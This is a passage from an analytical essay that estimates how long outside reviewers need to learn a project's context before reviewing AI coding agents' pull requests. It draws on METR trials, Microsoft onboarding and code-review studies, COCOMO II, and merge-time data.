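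The 9% is probably close to a minimum for reviewing AI code. These developers had almost all the context they needed, had asked for the code themselves, and checked it in small pieces as they went. They also accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and rejecting a bad suggestion takes less time than confirming that a good one is safe to merge. Someone new to the project who opens a finished 60-file pull request has none of these advantages.

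The developers' comments on the AI's mistakes are more relevant to an outside reviewer. One said that the AI often behaved like a new contributor to the repository and didn't pick "the right location to make the edits". Another said that he and his colleagues knew what data the code would handle in use, so they knew that one line had to stay for an odd case of backwards compatibility. The model lacked this information, and he found it very hard to convey. An outside reviewer would lack it too, and might well approve a change that deleted the line.

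Even these maintainers didn't know everything about their projects. One said Cursor had found a helper function for testing "that I didn't even know existed". Another, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) for the first time, thought the task would have taken him three more hours without AI. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of tasks they knew best. They say their results are consistent with AI substantially speeding up people who work in unfamiliar code, though the trial didn't test this. Most outside reviewers would be in that group.

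### Measurements with newer tools

METR began a follow-up study in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time METR estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals range from a clear speedup to a 9% slowdown.

METR considers these figures very weak evidence of how much AI now helps, because some developers refused to take part and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Another completed none of the tasks for which the coin flip ruled out AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, and METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates.

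Other methods give larger numbers. In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with the coding agent Claude Code in January. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Compared with the time the staff actually spent, these estimates implied time savings of 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the real gain. The result depends partly on how well the imagined engineer knows the project. If the engineer is new to it, the savings include hours of learning that METR's staff had done long before.

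Respondents to a May survey by METR (2026) thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

None of these newer figures separates time spent understanding a project from time spent on other work, though company records do measure review time separately. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a survey of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the software analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, time spent in review had grown several times faster than individual developers' gains from AI. This could mean that reviewers increasingly have to learn about code that nobody on their team wrote, but review time would also grow if they had more code to read.

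## How long newcomers take to become productive on a project

Many researchers have tracked how quickly new developers begin to produce work. Their records start when people know almost nothing about a project and cover months, whereas METR's timings covered an hour or two. But most of the records measure what newcomers produce, so how much they have learned has to be inferred.

Zhou and Mockus (2010), in *Developer Fluency*, counted the tasks that developers completed each month after they joined a project. The count levelled off within a few months in three small and medium projects, but took up to 12 months to do so in a large one. When Zhou and Mockus adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks, productivity kept rising for the whole three years they measured.

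Both results can be true if teams give harder work to people who know more. Suppose a developer finishes ten tasks in her sixth month and ten tasks that are twice as hard in her thirtieth. She is doing twice as much work, but her task count is the same. Zhou and Mockus also found that developers' tasks became steadily more central to the project over the three years, with more effect on customers, the rest of the system, other people's work and future development.

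### From months to hours

Ramp-up time overstates the time a newcomer spends learning, because he also does useful work along the way. A better estimate is the output he loses. If p(t) is his productivity at time t as a share of the level he eventually reaches, and he reaches that level after m months, the loss is

L = ∫₀ᵐ (1 − p(t)) dt

If productivity rises in a straight line from zero to full over 12 months, L is six months of work, or about 960 hours at 160 hours a month. If it starts at half the full level, L is three months, or 480 hours. The straight lines are assumptions, but any plausible curve for a year's ramp-up gives hundreds of hours. By contrast, METR's contractors, who needed to learn only enough to fix one issue, took 64 to 93 extra minutes.

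The difficulty-adjusted result makes even L uncertain. If a newcomer's productivity is still rising after three years, there is no final level to compare it with, and the measured loss grows with the length of the measurement period.

### Check-ins, lines and files at Microsoft

New hires often take several weeks to become as productive as existing employees, according to *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires* (Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues, 2017). For the thesis *Empirical Analyses of Software Contributor Productivity* (2017), Rastogi studied new developers in eight Microsoft product groups, including Windows, Office and Azure, over releases between 2009 and early 2014. New hires made up 14% to 49% of the developers in each group. Rastogi recorded when each new hire first checked in a change to the main version of the code, and when their output matched that of the median existing employee.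 The thesis gives these times only relative to one another, to keep Microsoft's figures confidential.

How long newcomers take to become productive depends heavily on how output is measured. New hires caught up first in the number of check-ins, then in lines changed, and last in the number of files changed. Depending on the product group, the median new hire needed 32–45% of the longest time to catch up on check-ins and 68–100% to catch up on files, or roughly twice as long. Rastogi used files as a measure because changing several of them requires understanding how they fit together, which the reviewer of a 60-file pull request also needs to understand.

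An early first check-in was a poor predictor of how soon someone would become fully productive. Across the eight groups and three measures, the correlation between the time to the first check-in and the further time to catch up ranged from +0.13 to −0.52, and most values were weak and negative. If anything, people who were slow to make their first change needed slightly less time afterwards, perhaps because they had learned more beforehand. New hires in the United States, where most developers worked, made their first check-in in less than half the median time of those elsewhere, but caught up only 4–8% sooner. Working near the core team evidently helps new hires get a first change accepted much more than it helps them learn the project.

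Experienced hires didn't catch up sooner than graduates. Developers with more than a year's experience took 22% longer to catch up on files changed. They should have been faster if new hires mainly lacked general skill, so this result suggests that not knowing the project held newcomers back. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Microsoft may have given the experienced hires harder work and the counts don't account for difficulty.

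Rastogi also surveyed 411 developers who had been at the company for 6 to 13 months. Of the 405 who answered a question about poor documentation, 267 said it lengthened the time to their first check-in. Another 75 said it shortened that time, which suggests that some misread the question. Developers in most groups also blamed old code, code that depended on other people's work, and waiting for access and permissions. When they could name other causes in their own words, the most common theme was whether they had a mentor.

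Counts of changes leave out much of what a newcomer has to learn. For *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams*, Ju, Sajnani and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 developers who had recently joined a team at Microsoft and 15 managers who had recently taken someone on. The newcomers had to learn about the code, the customers, the team's tools and processes, and who was responsible for what. The paper cites earlier research in which onboarding took more than six months, even for people who moved from another team in the same company. These people already know the company and many of its tools, so they presumably spend much of that time learning the new team's own work.

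Ten of the managers saw independence as the last checkpoint of onboarding. They looked for someone who could answer customers' questions, lead work on complex features and contribute new ideas. This is much closer to Naur's idea of having the theory of a program than a count of check-ins is, but a manager's judgement of independence doesn't measure how many hours it took to reach. Older interviews don't give hours either. In *The Ramp-Up Problem in Software Projects*, Sim and Holt (1998) called newcomers "software immigrants" and, according to Rastogi, looked for patterns in how new hires got to know a project and its surroundings.

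### How reviewers improve with practice

Studies of ramp-up time nearly always follow people who write code. The best evidence on reviewers comes from *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, in which Bosu, Greiler and Bird estimated what share of a reviewer's comments the author of the change would find useful. They examined about 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects. Seven developers rated 145 comments on their own code, and the researchers classified another 844 by hand. They then trained a program to classify the rest, chiefly by whether the author later changed the code within a line of the comment and whether anyone had marked the comment as resolved. The program misclassified about one comment in six.

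New employees' comments were the least useful in their first three months at Microsoft. The useful share rose over the first year in four of the five projects and then stayed roughly level. Reviewers who had changed a file before also made more useful comments on it than those who hadn't:

| Project | New hires → after first year | Never changed the file → had changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | 60% → 66% | 66% → 74% |
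| Bing | 62% → 67% | 60% → 71% |
| Visual Studio | 60% → 70% | 66% → 70% |
| Office | 60% → 68% | 67% → 72% |
| Exchange | 60–65%, no steady trend | 62% → 63% |

Having reviewed the same file before made a far bigger difference than either of these. When people reviewed a file for the first time, 32–37% of their comments were useful, compared with 65–71% when they had reviewed it before. The share rose until about the fifth review and then settled between 70% and 80%. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) gives a similar curve, presumably from the same records. The share started at 33%, rose to about 67% by the third review of the same part of the code, and reached the project's long-term average by the fourth.

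The new hires' 60% seems high, since everything in the project is unfamiliar to them at first. Reviewers' comments were useful 35% of the time on files they were reviewing for the first time and 68% of the time on files they had reviewed before. At those rates, new hires would reach 60% only if about three quarters of their comments were on files they had already reviewed. If so, they were learning a small part of the project well, and we can't infer much from their 60% about how they would have done on a change elsewhere in it.

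The file-level result suggests that an outside reviewer needs a handful of reviews, not a year at the company, to become useful on one part of the code. Bosu and colleagues also found that reviewers from other teams made a slightly higher share of useful comments than the author's own teammates, although the difference was under 1.5 percentage points in four of the five projects. Teams may have invited these outside reviewers because they already knew the code.

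The curve can be converted into hours only roughly. The reviews that Gullstrand Heander and colleagues observed at another company lasted 19 minutes on average, so four reviews of that length would take about an hour and a quarter. That is close to the extra time METR's contractors needed, but the match may well be accidental. Microsoft's reviewers could also learn about a file between reviews, by working on code near it or talking to the people who wrote it, and the Microsoft study didn't measure that time.

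The share of useful comments also measures only part of a reviewer's job. Bosu and colleagues classed comments about spelling and indentation as useful, so a reviewer who noticed only such details could score well. They classed questions asked to understand the code as not useful, so some of the first-time reviewers' low share reflects people learning. Most importantly, the share excludes problems that nobody raised, so a first-time reviewer who approves a duplicated retry mechanism without comment doesn't lower their score.

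Even experienced reviewers reported few serious faults. According to Czerwonka and colleagues, about 15% of comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. Advice about maintenance depends on a project's conventions and plans, which a newcomer is unlikely to know.

Comments also became less useful as changes touched more files. Czerwonka and colleagues say the decline was noticeable only from about 20 files, a third as many as in the billing example. Bosu and colleagues suggest that reviewers skim large changes, then raise false alarms or ask more questions to understand them. A larger change may require more context, but it is also more tiring to read, and the share of useful comments doesn't distinguish between these effects.

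### The time of the people who teach

Newcomers learning a project also take up their colleagues' time, because somebody usually has to answer their questions. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, based a rule on this in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). The rule is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. In one of his examples, a manager adds two people to a late project and an experienced colleague trains them for a month. This takes three person-months that weren't in the original plan, one of them from someone who could otherwise have been building the product. Brooks added that the manager also has to divide up the work again and that a bigger team needs more communication.

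He admitted that the rule was a gross simplification, and his month of training was an assumption. Later work supports the idea that teaching newcomers takes a lot of time, but is no more precise about how much. *Software Solutions for Newcomers' Onboarding in Software Projects* (Santos, Felizardo and colleagues, 2024) describes mentoring as costly and hard to extend to many newcomers, and cites senior developers who said that mentoring affected their own productivity. It also warns that new hires left to read the code without help take a long time to adjust. Leaving them to do so can therefore save experienced members' time, but it takes more of the newcomers' time.

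The same choice comes up in a single review. In the billing example, the outsider needed 6 hours to learn the context and 2 to judge the change. Suppose an hour with a colleague who knows the system cuts her learning to 3 hours, including the conversation. The review then takes 5 hours of her time and 1 of his, for a total of 6 instead of 8. But if he already knows 90% of the context, he could review the change himself in 2.6 hours, so the company is using 5 of her hours to save 1.6 of his. For this review alone, that makes sense only if his time is worth more than three times as much as hers, or if he is so busy that the change would otherwise wait for days.

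Some companies are in that position with agents' pull requests, because the few people who know a system can't read everything that agents write for it. Timing only the outsider is also misleading. In the invented example, it would show that her review dropped from 8 hours to 5, but it would leave out the hour her colleague spent helping her.

### Ramp-up when agents write the code

The Microsoft records and the Zhou and Mockus study predate coding agents, which weaken the link between what newcomers produce and what they know. One measure of onboarding is the number of days until a new hire's tenth pull request. When people wrote their own code, ten accepted pull requests meant at least that the new hire had found the right files and satisfied a reviewer ten times. With an agent, a new hire can open ten pull requests in the first week without having read most of the code in them. If the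 number of days falls, the company may be getting useful work sooner, but the drop doesn't show that new hires understand the project sooner.

The measures in the older studies have the same problem. An agent can raise a newcomer's counts of check-ins, lines and files, so catching up on the number of files no longer implies that the newcomer knows how they fit together. The program that Bosu and colleagues used would also be less reliable on agents' work. It relied heavily on whether the author changed the code after a comment. A human author who knows the project will sometimes refuse a bad suggestion, but an agent may do whatever the reviewer asks.

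AI may well shorten the time it takes to learn a project. Becker and colleagues thought their results were consistent with large gains for people working in unfamiliar code, and a new hire can ask an agent basic questions they would hesitate to ask a busy colleague. But researchers have usually tested onboarding tools weakly. Santos and colleagues reviewed 32 studies, published up to 2023, of software meant to help newcomers. The software most often recommended things such as which task to start with or whom to ask, and researchers most often tested it in laboratory experiments. Such tests can show that a tool helps someone find a file, but they provide little evidence of how well that person knows the project six months later.

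A company could find out more by giving AI tools to only some new hires, chosen at random. After three months, it could test what both groups know by having them review the same changes, much as METR had people score solutions, and checking how often they agree with the maintainers. The test would be more useful if some of the changes left out something the project needed, since a count of pull requests can't show whether a new hire would notice the omission.

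### One change compared with a whole job

A reviewer may need far less context than a new author because he has to understand only one change. He doesn't need to know who is responsible for what across the team or how to plan next year's features, and he can often do without the permissions and software set-up that delayed Microsoft's new hires. The diff also shows him the relevant code, so he can avoid some of the fruitless searching done by the students in Wilson and colleagues' study. For these reasons, the hundreds of hours implied by a year's ramp-up are a very poor estimate of the time one review requires.

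Other parts of the job demand more of a reviewer than of an author. An author needs to find one solution that works, but a reviewer should also know whether the project already has a better one and whether the change omits something it needs. An author learns some of this when tests fail and colleagues object to early attempts. An outside reviewer gets no such correction, because raising objections is the reviewer's job.

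Teams also protect new authors by choosing their work. Ju and colleagues describe how a simple task, such as documenting part of the code, can help a new developer learn the team's workflow and tools, but soon becomes inappropriate as the developer learns more. New authors have time to work up to harder tasks. In the projects Zhou and Mockus studied, tasks were still becoming more central after three years. An outsider who reviews an agent's work has to review whatever the agent was asked to build. If that is a new way of handling payments across 60 files, the reviewer starts with work that a team would normally keep from a newcomer for a long time.

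## Whether the cost follows the size of the codebase or the size of the change

Zhou and Mockus found that newcomers' output took up to a year to level off in a large project but only a few months in smaller ones, so learning time may well grow with the size of the codebase. But a reviewer needs to understand only one change, and most of a large codebase may be irrelevant to it.

Suppose an agent submits a 50-line change to a repository of 10,000 lines, and an outsider needs an hour to learn the context for it. Another agent submits a similar 50-line change to a repository of a million lines. If the learning time is proportional to the size of the codebase, the outsider needs 100 hours for the second change, which is hard to believe. If each tenfold increase in size adds a fixed half hour, she needs two hours. If the learning time depends instead on how much code the change touches and relies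 on, she needs one hour in both repositories, provided that amount is the same in each.

A reviewer has a reason to look beyond the 50 lines and everything they call, because the agent may have missed existing code it should have used, and that code could be anywhere in the repository. A codebase a hundred times larger needn't take a hundred times as much searching, because a good search tool or a sensible folder structure lets her skip nearly all of it. But the same 50 lines, calling the same code, could still take longer to review in a larger codebase.

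### How COCOMO II charges for unfamiliar code

COCOMO II (Constructive Cost Model) is a set of formulas for estimating how much work a software project will take, which researchers at the University of Southern California calibrated on 161 projects. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) includes a formula for existing code that a team adapts to a new use. It converts the adapted lines into an equivalent number of new lines by multiplying them by a modifier, AAM. For small and moderate modifications, the modifier is

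AAM = [AA + AAF(1 + 0.02 · SU · UNFM)] / 100

| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| AA | Work to assess whether the code suits its new use and to fit it into the product | 0 to 8 |
| AAF | Amount of modification: 0.4·DM + 0.3·CM + 0.3·IM | up to 50 in this formula |
| DM, CM | Percentages of the design and of the code that the team changes | 0 to 100 |
| IM | Integration and testing work, as a percentage of the normal amount for software of that size | 0 to 100 or more |
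| SU | Penalty for code that is hard to understand | 10 (very clear) to 50 (very obscure) |
| UNFM | The programmer's unfamiliarity with the code | 0 (works with it daily) to 1 (has never seen it) |

The 0.02 factor makes the understanding penalty grow with the amount of modification until AAF reaches 50. Above 50, a second version of the formula keeps the penalty at SU · UNFM.

Suppose a team adapts 10,000 lines, and DM, CM and IM are all 20, so AAF is 8 + 6 + 6 = 20. The code is of average clarity (SU = 30), and assessing it takes no extra work (AA = 0). For a developer who knows the code, the modifier is 20/100 = 0.2, so the job counts as 2,000 new lines. For a developer who has never seen it, the modifier is 20 × 1.6/100 = 0.32, so the job counts as 3,200 new lines, which is 1,200 more.

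The size of the surrounding code does not affect this result. If the team made the same modifications inside a component of a million lines, AAF would fall from 20 to 0.2, and the result for the unfamiliar developer would again be 1,000,000 × 0.0032 = 3,200 lines. Only the lines added by AA would grow with the component, because AA is a percentage of all the code the team adapts. An AA of 4 adds 400 lines to the small job and 40,000 to the large one. But AA covers the effort of deciding whether to adopt the code at all, and the owners of an existing project have already made that decision.

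For maintenance, the manual omits AA and multiplies the number of added and modified lines by 1 + (SU/100) · UNFM. A 50-line change therefore counts as 50 lines for someone who knows the code, 65 for a newcomer to code of average clarity, and 75 at worst. The size of the repository isn't part of the formula. The previous version of the model started from the size of the whole product. According to the USC Center for Software Engineering, applying COCOMO II's adjustments for scale to a 10-million-line product gave estimates that were too large, because most of the product was unchanged. This is useful evidence that effort follows the size of the change, since it comes from people who had considered the alternative, but the manual gives no figures for the comparison.

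### Why the penalty is at most a doubling

With the most obscure code and a complete newcomer, SU is 50 and UNFM is 1, so the bracketed part of the formula equals 2. Leaving AA aside, the newcomer needs twice the effort of someone familiar with the code. Learning the context then takes up half of the newcomer's effort, compared with 37.5% in the worked example. METR's contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

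Much of the gap comes from the length of the work. COCOMO II's penalty is a percentage of the job, so it adds almost no time to a tiny job, whereas METR's contractors seem to have lost about the same time on every issue. The earlier estimate was 70 minutes of learning plus 2.1 minutes for each minute a maintainer would need. At that rate, a contractor would take 16 times as long as a maintainer on a five-minute issue but 2.13 times as long on a 40-hour job, which is close to COCOMO II's limit. The match may be luck, because the estimate rests on so few timings.

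The data behind COCOMO II include an entry cost. The manual cites an analysis of nearly 3,000 modules reused by NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory. Reusing a module cost about 5% as much as writing it, even if nobody changed a line. Small changes were also disproportionately expensive, partly because programmers had to understand the module first. But the entry cost grows with the size of the module, not the size of the system around it.

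In hours, COCOMO II's penalty is large. The model's average rate is 2.94 person-months per thousand lines, before adjustments for scale and other conditions. At 152 hours a month, that comes to about 27 minutes per line. The 15 extra lines it adds for a newcomer making a 50-line change would therefore take almost seven hours, several times what METR's contractors lost. The rate covers design and testing as well as coding, and a model calibrated on whole projects is a poor guide to a single small change. But the calculation shows that the model's ratio is low partly because its familiar developer is so slow, whereas METR's maintainers fixed half their issues in five minutes each.

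A project lasting months also gives people time to learn, while METR's contractors had only the first hour or two. COCOMO II uses one unfamiliarity rating for the whole job, so that rating has to cover both the weeks when a newcomer is lost and the months after he has learned the code. The formula also describes people who modify code, so its baseline includes writing and testing that a reviewer doesn't do. Because a review involves less of this other work, learning could take a larger share of it than the model's 50%.

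### Code that reviewers name outside the change

Farrag looked at whether codebase size affects what reviewers write. The study covers 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 public GitHub repositories. Each comment started a discussion of a particular line, and none came from the pull request's author or a recognised bot. A program picked out the names of files, folders, functions and similar items in each comment and looked them up in the repository as it was before the change. It counted a comment if a name matched something outside the files the agent had changed. For example, one reviewer's entire comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function", and that function was in a file the agent hadn't changed. The program found that 6.5% of the comments named existing code outside the changed files.

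Larger repositories contain more names, so they also produce more accidental matches. A reviewer who mentions a function called "parse" may mean one from a standard library, but a big repository may have its own "parse". To estimate how often this happens, Farrag ran a negative control by looking up the same names in an unrelated repository of similar size, where any match must be accidental. There, 1.1% of comments produced a match. The share of comments with a match in the project's own repository rose by 2.46 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of code files, and accidental matches accounted for 0.57 of those points. The remaining rise was 1.89 points, or 1.11 after adjustment for the agent, the month and the reviewer's standing in the project (95% confidence interval: 0.43 to 1.79).

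In the main analysis, the odds that a comment named outside code were 1.35 times as high for each tenfold increase in code files (1.15 to 1.59). If the files are of similar length, going from 10,000 lines to a million is two such increases, which multiplies the odds by 1.35², or about 1.8. If 3.5% of comments named outside code in the smaller codebase, about 6.2% would in the larger one, which is less than double for a codebase 100 times the size.

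Most of the rise came between small and mid-sized repositories. Below 1,500 code files, each tenfold increase in files multiplied the odds by 1.67 (1.14 to 2.43). Above that, the estimate was 0.97 (0.67 to 1.41), which is compatible with either a fall or a continued rise. Farrag chose the dividing line after seeing the data, though a separate test for a curve also suggested that the rise flattens. The billing system in the earlier example has two million lines, or 10,000 files at 200 lines each, so it is in the range where the study is least informative.

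Farrag offers two explanations for the rise. A larger repository may contain more helpers and conventions for a reviewer to bring up. Or whoever wrote the change may have seen only part of the repository, and a larger repository leaves more unseen. The second explanation suggests that the rise should be steeper for agents than for people who work on the project. In the planned comparison it was slightly steeper, by a ratio of 1.15 (1.04 to 1.27), but the ratio fell to 0.99 once Farrag accounted for differences in the agents and months. Comparing pull requests within the same repository and month gave 1.06 (0.92 to 1.22). There is therefore no robust difference in the rise between agents' and people's work, although some of the supposedly human pull requests may have involved an agent that left no trace.

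In a sample of 600 comments that language models and some human readers checked, the program found only 44% of the true references, though about 80% of its matches were right. It can't recognise a reference in ordinary prose, such as "we already have something for this". It also ignores names that occur in too many files, so it probably misses more references in large repositories and understates the rise. The sample contained only 21 missed references, far too few to confirm this.

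Farrag then used the checked comments to estimate the program's errors and correct for them. In a simpler model than the main one, this reduced the odds ratio from 1.56 to 1.22, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.69. The interval includes 1, which means no effect, so repository size could make no difference. The correction is imprecise because it rests on 300 checked comments, and it doesn't show that the main result is wrong, but it does show that the result depends on trusting a program that misses more than half of the references.

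Even a secure result wouldn't separate the effect of codebase size from the effect of change size, because agents' pull requests were larger in larger repositories. A typical one had about 130 changed lines in the smallest third of repositories and about 200 in the largest third, and the median number of changed files rose from three to five. The main estimate doesn't hold the size of the change fixed. Farrag found that the rise remained when pull requests touched the same share of a repository's files, but this doesn't hold size fixed either, because 1% of the files is one file in a repository of 100 and 100 files in a repository of 10,000.

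The study's main limitation is that it counts references to outside code rather than time spent reviewing. A maintainer who remembers a helper function can point to it in ten seconds, while an outsider may search for an hour, find nothing and leave no comment, so the count could fall as the time rises. Farrag expected owners, members and collaborators to name outside code more often than other reviewers did, since they should know more of it, but they didn't (odds ratio 0.89, from 0.68 to 1.17). Some of the other reviewers were experienced contributors, which weakens the test, but naming outside code is evidently not a good sign of who has the context.

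### Waiting times and larger changes

*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) examines how long agents' pull requests wait before someone merges or closes them. In 392 public repositories, about two fifths of the variation in waiting times was between repositories rather than among pull requests in the same repository, even after accounting for the agent, the size and type of the change, and the repository's popularity, language and activity. The size and age of the codebase together explained less than 1% of the remaining differences between repositories.

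So the repository clearly matters, but its size seems to matter little. Popularity and activity, which tend to be higher in large projects, may already account for some of the influence of size. Waiting time is also a bad measure of review time, as Russo acknowledges. Of the merged pull requests, 58% were merged within six minutes, too soon for anyone to have read much, and others spent days in a queue. Among merged pull requests that drew at least one review or comment, which took a median of 2.2 hours to merge, size and age still explained only 2.6% of the remaining differences between repositories.

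Most of the reviewers in these results probably knew the project already, so the results are only weak evidence against the codebase-size hypothesis. In the formula T = K(1 − f) + r, a maintainer whose familiarity f is close to 1 spends almost no time learning context, however large K is. K could be ten times larger in a big repository without making the maintainers' reviews much longer. Testing whether the time needed to learn the context depends on codebase size requires reviewers who don't already have that context.

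Repositories also differed more in how they treated agents' pull requests than in how they treated people's. The variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents (1.41 to 2.18). Among pull requests that waited for hours, being in a slow repository (slower than the average by one standard deviation) made the typical wait 2.8 times as long for agents' work and 2.2 times as long for people's. Russo accounted for how widely changes were spread across files and folders, but this barely altered the difference. The cause is unknown. It could be something reviewers had to learn, but it could just as easily be unwritten rules about agents' work or which agent each project uses.

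Research on the size of the change more consistently suggests that larger changes do worse in review. *The Dose Makes the Agent* (Destefanis et al., 2026) examined how a change's size relates to its chance of being merged and to friction during review. According to Farrag, it found a negative relation for every agent, which presumably means that larger changes had a lower chance of being merged and met more friction. Farrag also cites a study of failed pull requests in which projects merged larger changes less often. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) included changed lines and changed files as possible predictors of a merge, but the strongest predictor was whether reviewers engaged with the pull request. Bosu and colleagues found at Microsoft that reviewers' comments were less useful when a change touched more files.

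These results don't show that the cost of learning the context follows the footprint, because a longer change takes longer to judge even for someone who knows everything about the project. That time is part of r, not K, so all of these results could occur even if learning the context took no time. A fair test would give outsiders and maintainers 50-line changes in repositories of 10,000 and a million lines. In each repository, one change would depend on two other files and another on forty. The extra time outsiders took compared with maintainers would show whether the size of the repository or the footprint mattered more. No published study seems to have done this.

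If the footprint does set the cost, it matters whether agents make wider changes than people. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Much?* that commits made with a coding agent tend to add more lines in more files, but the difference in files is small. The widest quarter of AI-assisted commits touched at least four files, compared with three for people's commits. Agents' pull requests, which are what a reviewer sees, were no wider than people's. The median was three files for both in Russo's data, and five for agents and six for people in Farrag's comparison. On this evidence, agents would raise a team's context cost mainly by submitting more changes, though a count of changed files leaves out the unchanged code those files depend on.

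### Coupling and modularity

How far a change's effects spread depends on coupling, the degree to which parts of a program depend on one another. The USC Center for Software Engineering cites a formula for the number of connections that programmers have to check after modifying k of a program's m modules:

N = k(m − k) + k(k − 1)/2

If every pair of modules in a 10-module project is connected, changing 2 modules means checking 17 of the 45 connections, 16 between modified and unmodified modules and 1 between the two modified ones. A change to 20% of the modules therefore requires checking 38% of the connections.

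For a 50-line change within one module, k is 1 and N is m − 1. If modules average 500 lines, the 10,000-line repository has 20 modules and the million-line repository has 2,000, so the reviewer has 19 connections to check in the first and 1,999 in the second. The cost is almost proportional to the size of the codebase. This result, which seemed hard to believe at the start, follows from the formula's assumption that every module connects to every other.

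In a modular program, each part does one job and connects to only a few others. If no module connects to more than five others, a change to one module requires at most five checks, whether the repository has 20 modules or 2,000. The amount of work then depends on the change's footprint, not the size of the codebase. Real programs are somewhere between modular and entangled, so neither hypothesis is true of software in general. How much work a large codebase creates for an outsider depends on how entangled its parts are.

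COCOMO II's SU rating accounts for this. Strong modularity scores 10 for structure, and "spaghetti code" with high coupling scores 50. If the other aspects of a program's clarity score the same as its structure, a newcomer's penalty on a small modification is 20% in the modular program and 100% in the tangled one. The ratings are subjective, but in this model the penalty depends heavily on how a program is built and not at all on its total size.

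The same rating also accounts for the limits of modularity. SU is the average of three scores: structure, how clearly the program corresponds to the activity it serves, and how well the code and documentation explain themselves, including the reasons for the design. A perfectly modular program with the worst scores on the other two has an SU of (10 + 50 + 50)/3, or about 37, which is worse than average. In the billing example, tidy modules would help the reviewer find everything that depends on the retry code, but she couldn't learn from them whether certain cards get no second attempt because of a contract with a bank.

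Modularity also helps only partly when the agent has missed existing code it should have used. If the project keeps all its retry logic in one module, a reviewer who knows about that module can check it in minutes. An outsider first has to find out that it exists, which may take some time in a repository with 2,000 modules. This is probably the best remaining reason to think that codebase size matters in well-built software, and it fits Farrag's finding that reviewers in mid-sized repositories name outside code more often than those in small ones.

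Knowing one module well may be enough for most reviews of that module. Farrag cites research by Thongtanunam and colleagues (2016) in which modules tended to have more defects after release when more of their reviewers lacked expertise in them. Reviewers at Microsoft also improved file by file. A team with a modular codebase could therefore have an outsider review one part before she learns the rest.

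The saving lasts only while the program stays modular, and reviewers are partly responsible for keeping it that way. Agents can damage a program's structure much as group B's patches would have in Naur's example, though on a smaller scale. In one Python project, according to Farrag's summary of a study by Huang and colleagues (2026), agents often ignored opportunities to reuse existing code. Reviewers can't be relied on to object. Another study Farrag cites found that when changes significantly altered a program's module structure, developers discussed the architectural impact in only about a third of cases. An outsider is especially likely to miss a second retry mechanism, because each copy can look tidy on its own. Once it is merged, the next reviewer has to check two places instead of one for the same 50-line change.

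## What records and surveys show about people reviewing agents' pull requests

In public repositories, agents' pull requests merge faster than people's, although they ought to wait longer if reviewers have to spend hours learning a project before they can judge an agent's work. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the histories of 2,860 GitHub repositories with pull requests from both agents and people. In May 2025, the median time to merge was about 20 minutes for agents' pull requests and five hours for people's. By early 2026, it had risen to two or three hours for agents' and about eight hours for people's, so agents' changes still merged roughly three times as fast.

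These figures don't rule out that an outsider would need hours to learn the context for a proper review. Agents' changes might merge faster because they are smaller or easier, because nobody reviews them, or because the developers who review them also gave the agents their instructions.

### Why agents' changes merge faster

Size probably explains little of the gap. In Russo and Farrag's data, agents' pull requests touch about as many files as people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people in popular Python repositories, and found that most differences were small in practice. But developers mostly used agents for repetitive, well-structured tasks, and projects tended to merge agents' work more often when the task was narrow than when it required a broad understanding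 of context. Agents' changes may therefore be easier to judge without being smaller. For example, a reviewer needs less context to judge fifty lines of tests for an existing function than fifty lines that change how a company retries payments.

A lack of review explains much more, at least for 2025. Early in the period that Agarwal and colleagues studied, more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review, compared with about 14% of people's. If the unreviewed changes merged first, nobody had reviewed the median change, so the 20-minute figure doesn't measure how long a review took. By February 2026, the unreviewed share of agents' changes had fallen to about 12%. Meanwhile, their median time to merge rose at least sixfold, while the time for people's changes rose by about 60%. This fits with people reviewing agents' work more often. But agents' changes still merged three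 times as fast as people's once similar shares of both went unreviewed, so something else must explain the remaining gap.

The best candidate is that many developers review the work of agents they directed themselves. Agarwal and colleagues recorded who took part in each review and averaged the shares across projects:

| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
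|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The top row is higher than the 12% and 14% for early 2026 because it covers the whole period and gives small projects the same weight as large ones. Among changes that somebody reviewed, the author or the agent's operator was the only person involved in about 61% of agents' changes and 31% of people's.

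A developer who directed an agent knows what he asked for and usually knows the project, so he has little context left to learn when he opens the diff. He may have learned some of it before the pull request existed, while planning the task or watching the agent work. Agarwal and colleagues point out that he is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but is reviewing his own work if the agent counts as a tool. His knowledge falls between an author's and an independent reviewer's, because he knows the purpose of the change but may never have seen the code. Comparing merge times for changes that operators reviewed alone with those that colleagues reviewed would show how much of the gap this prior knowledge explains.

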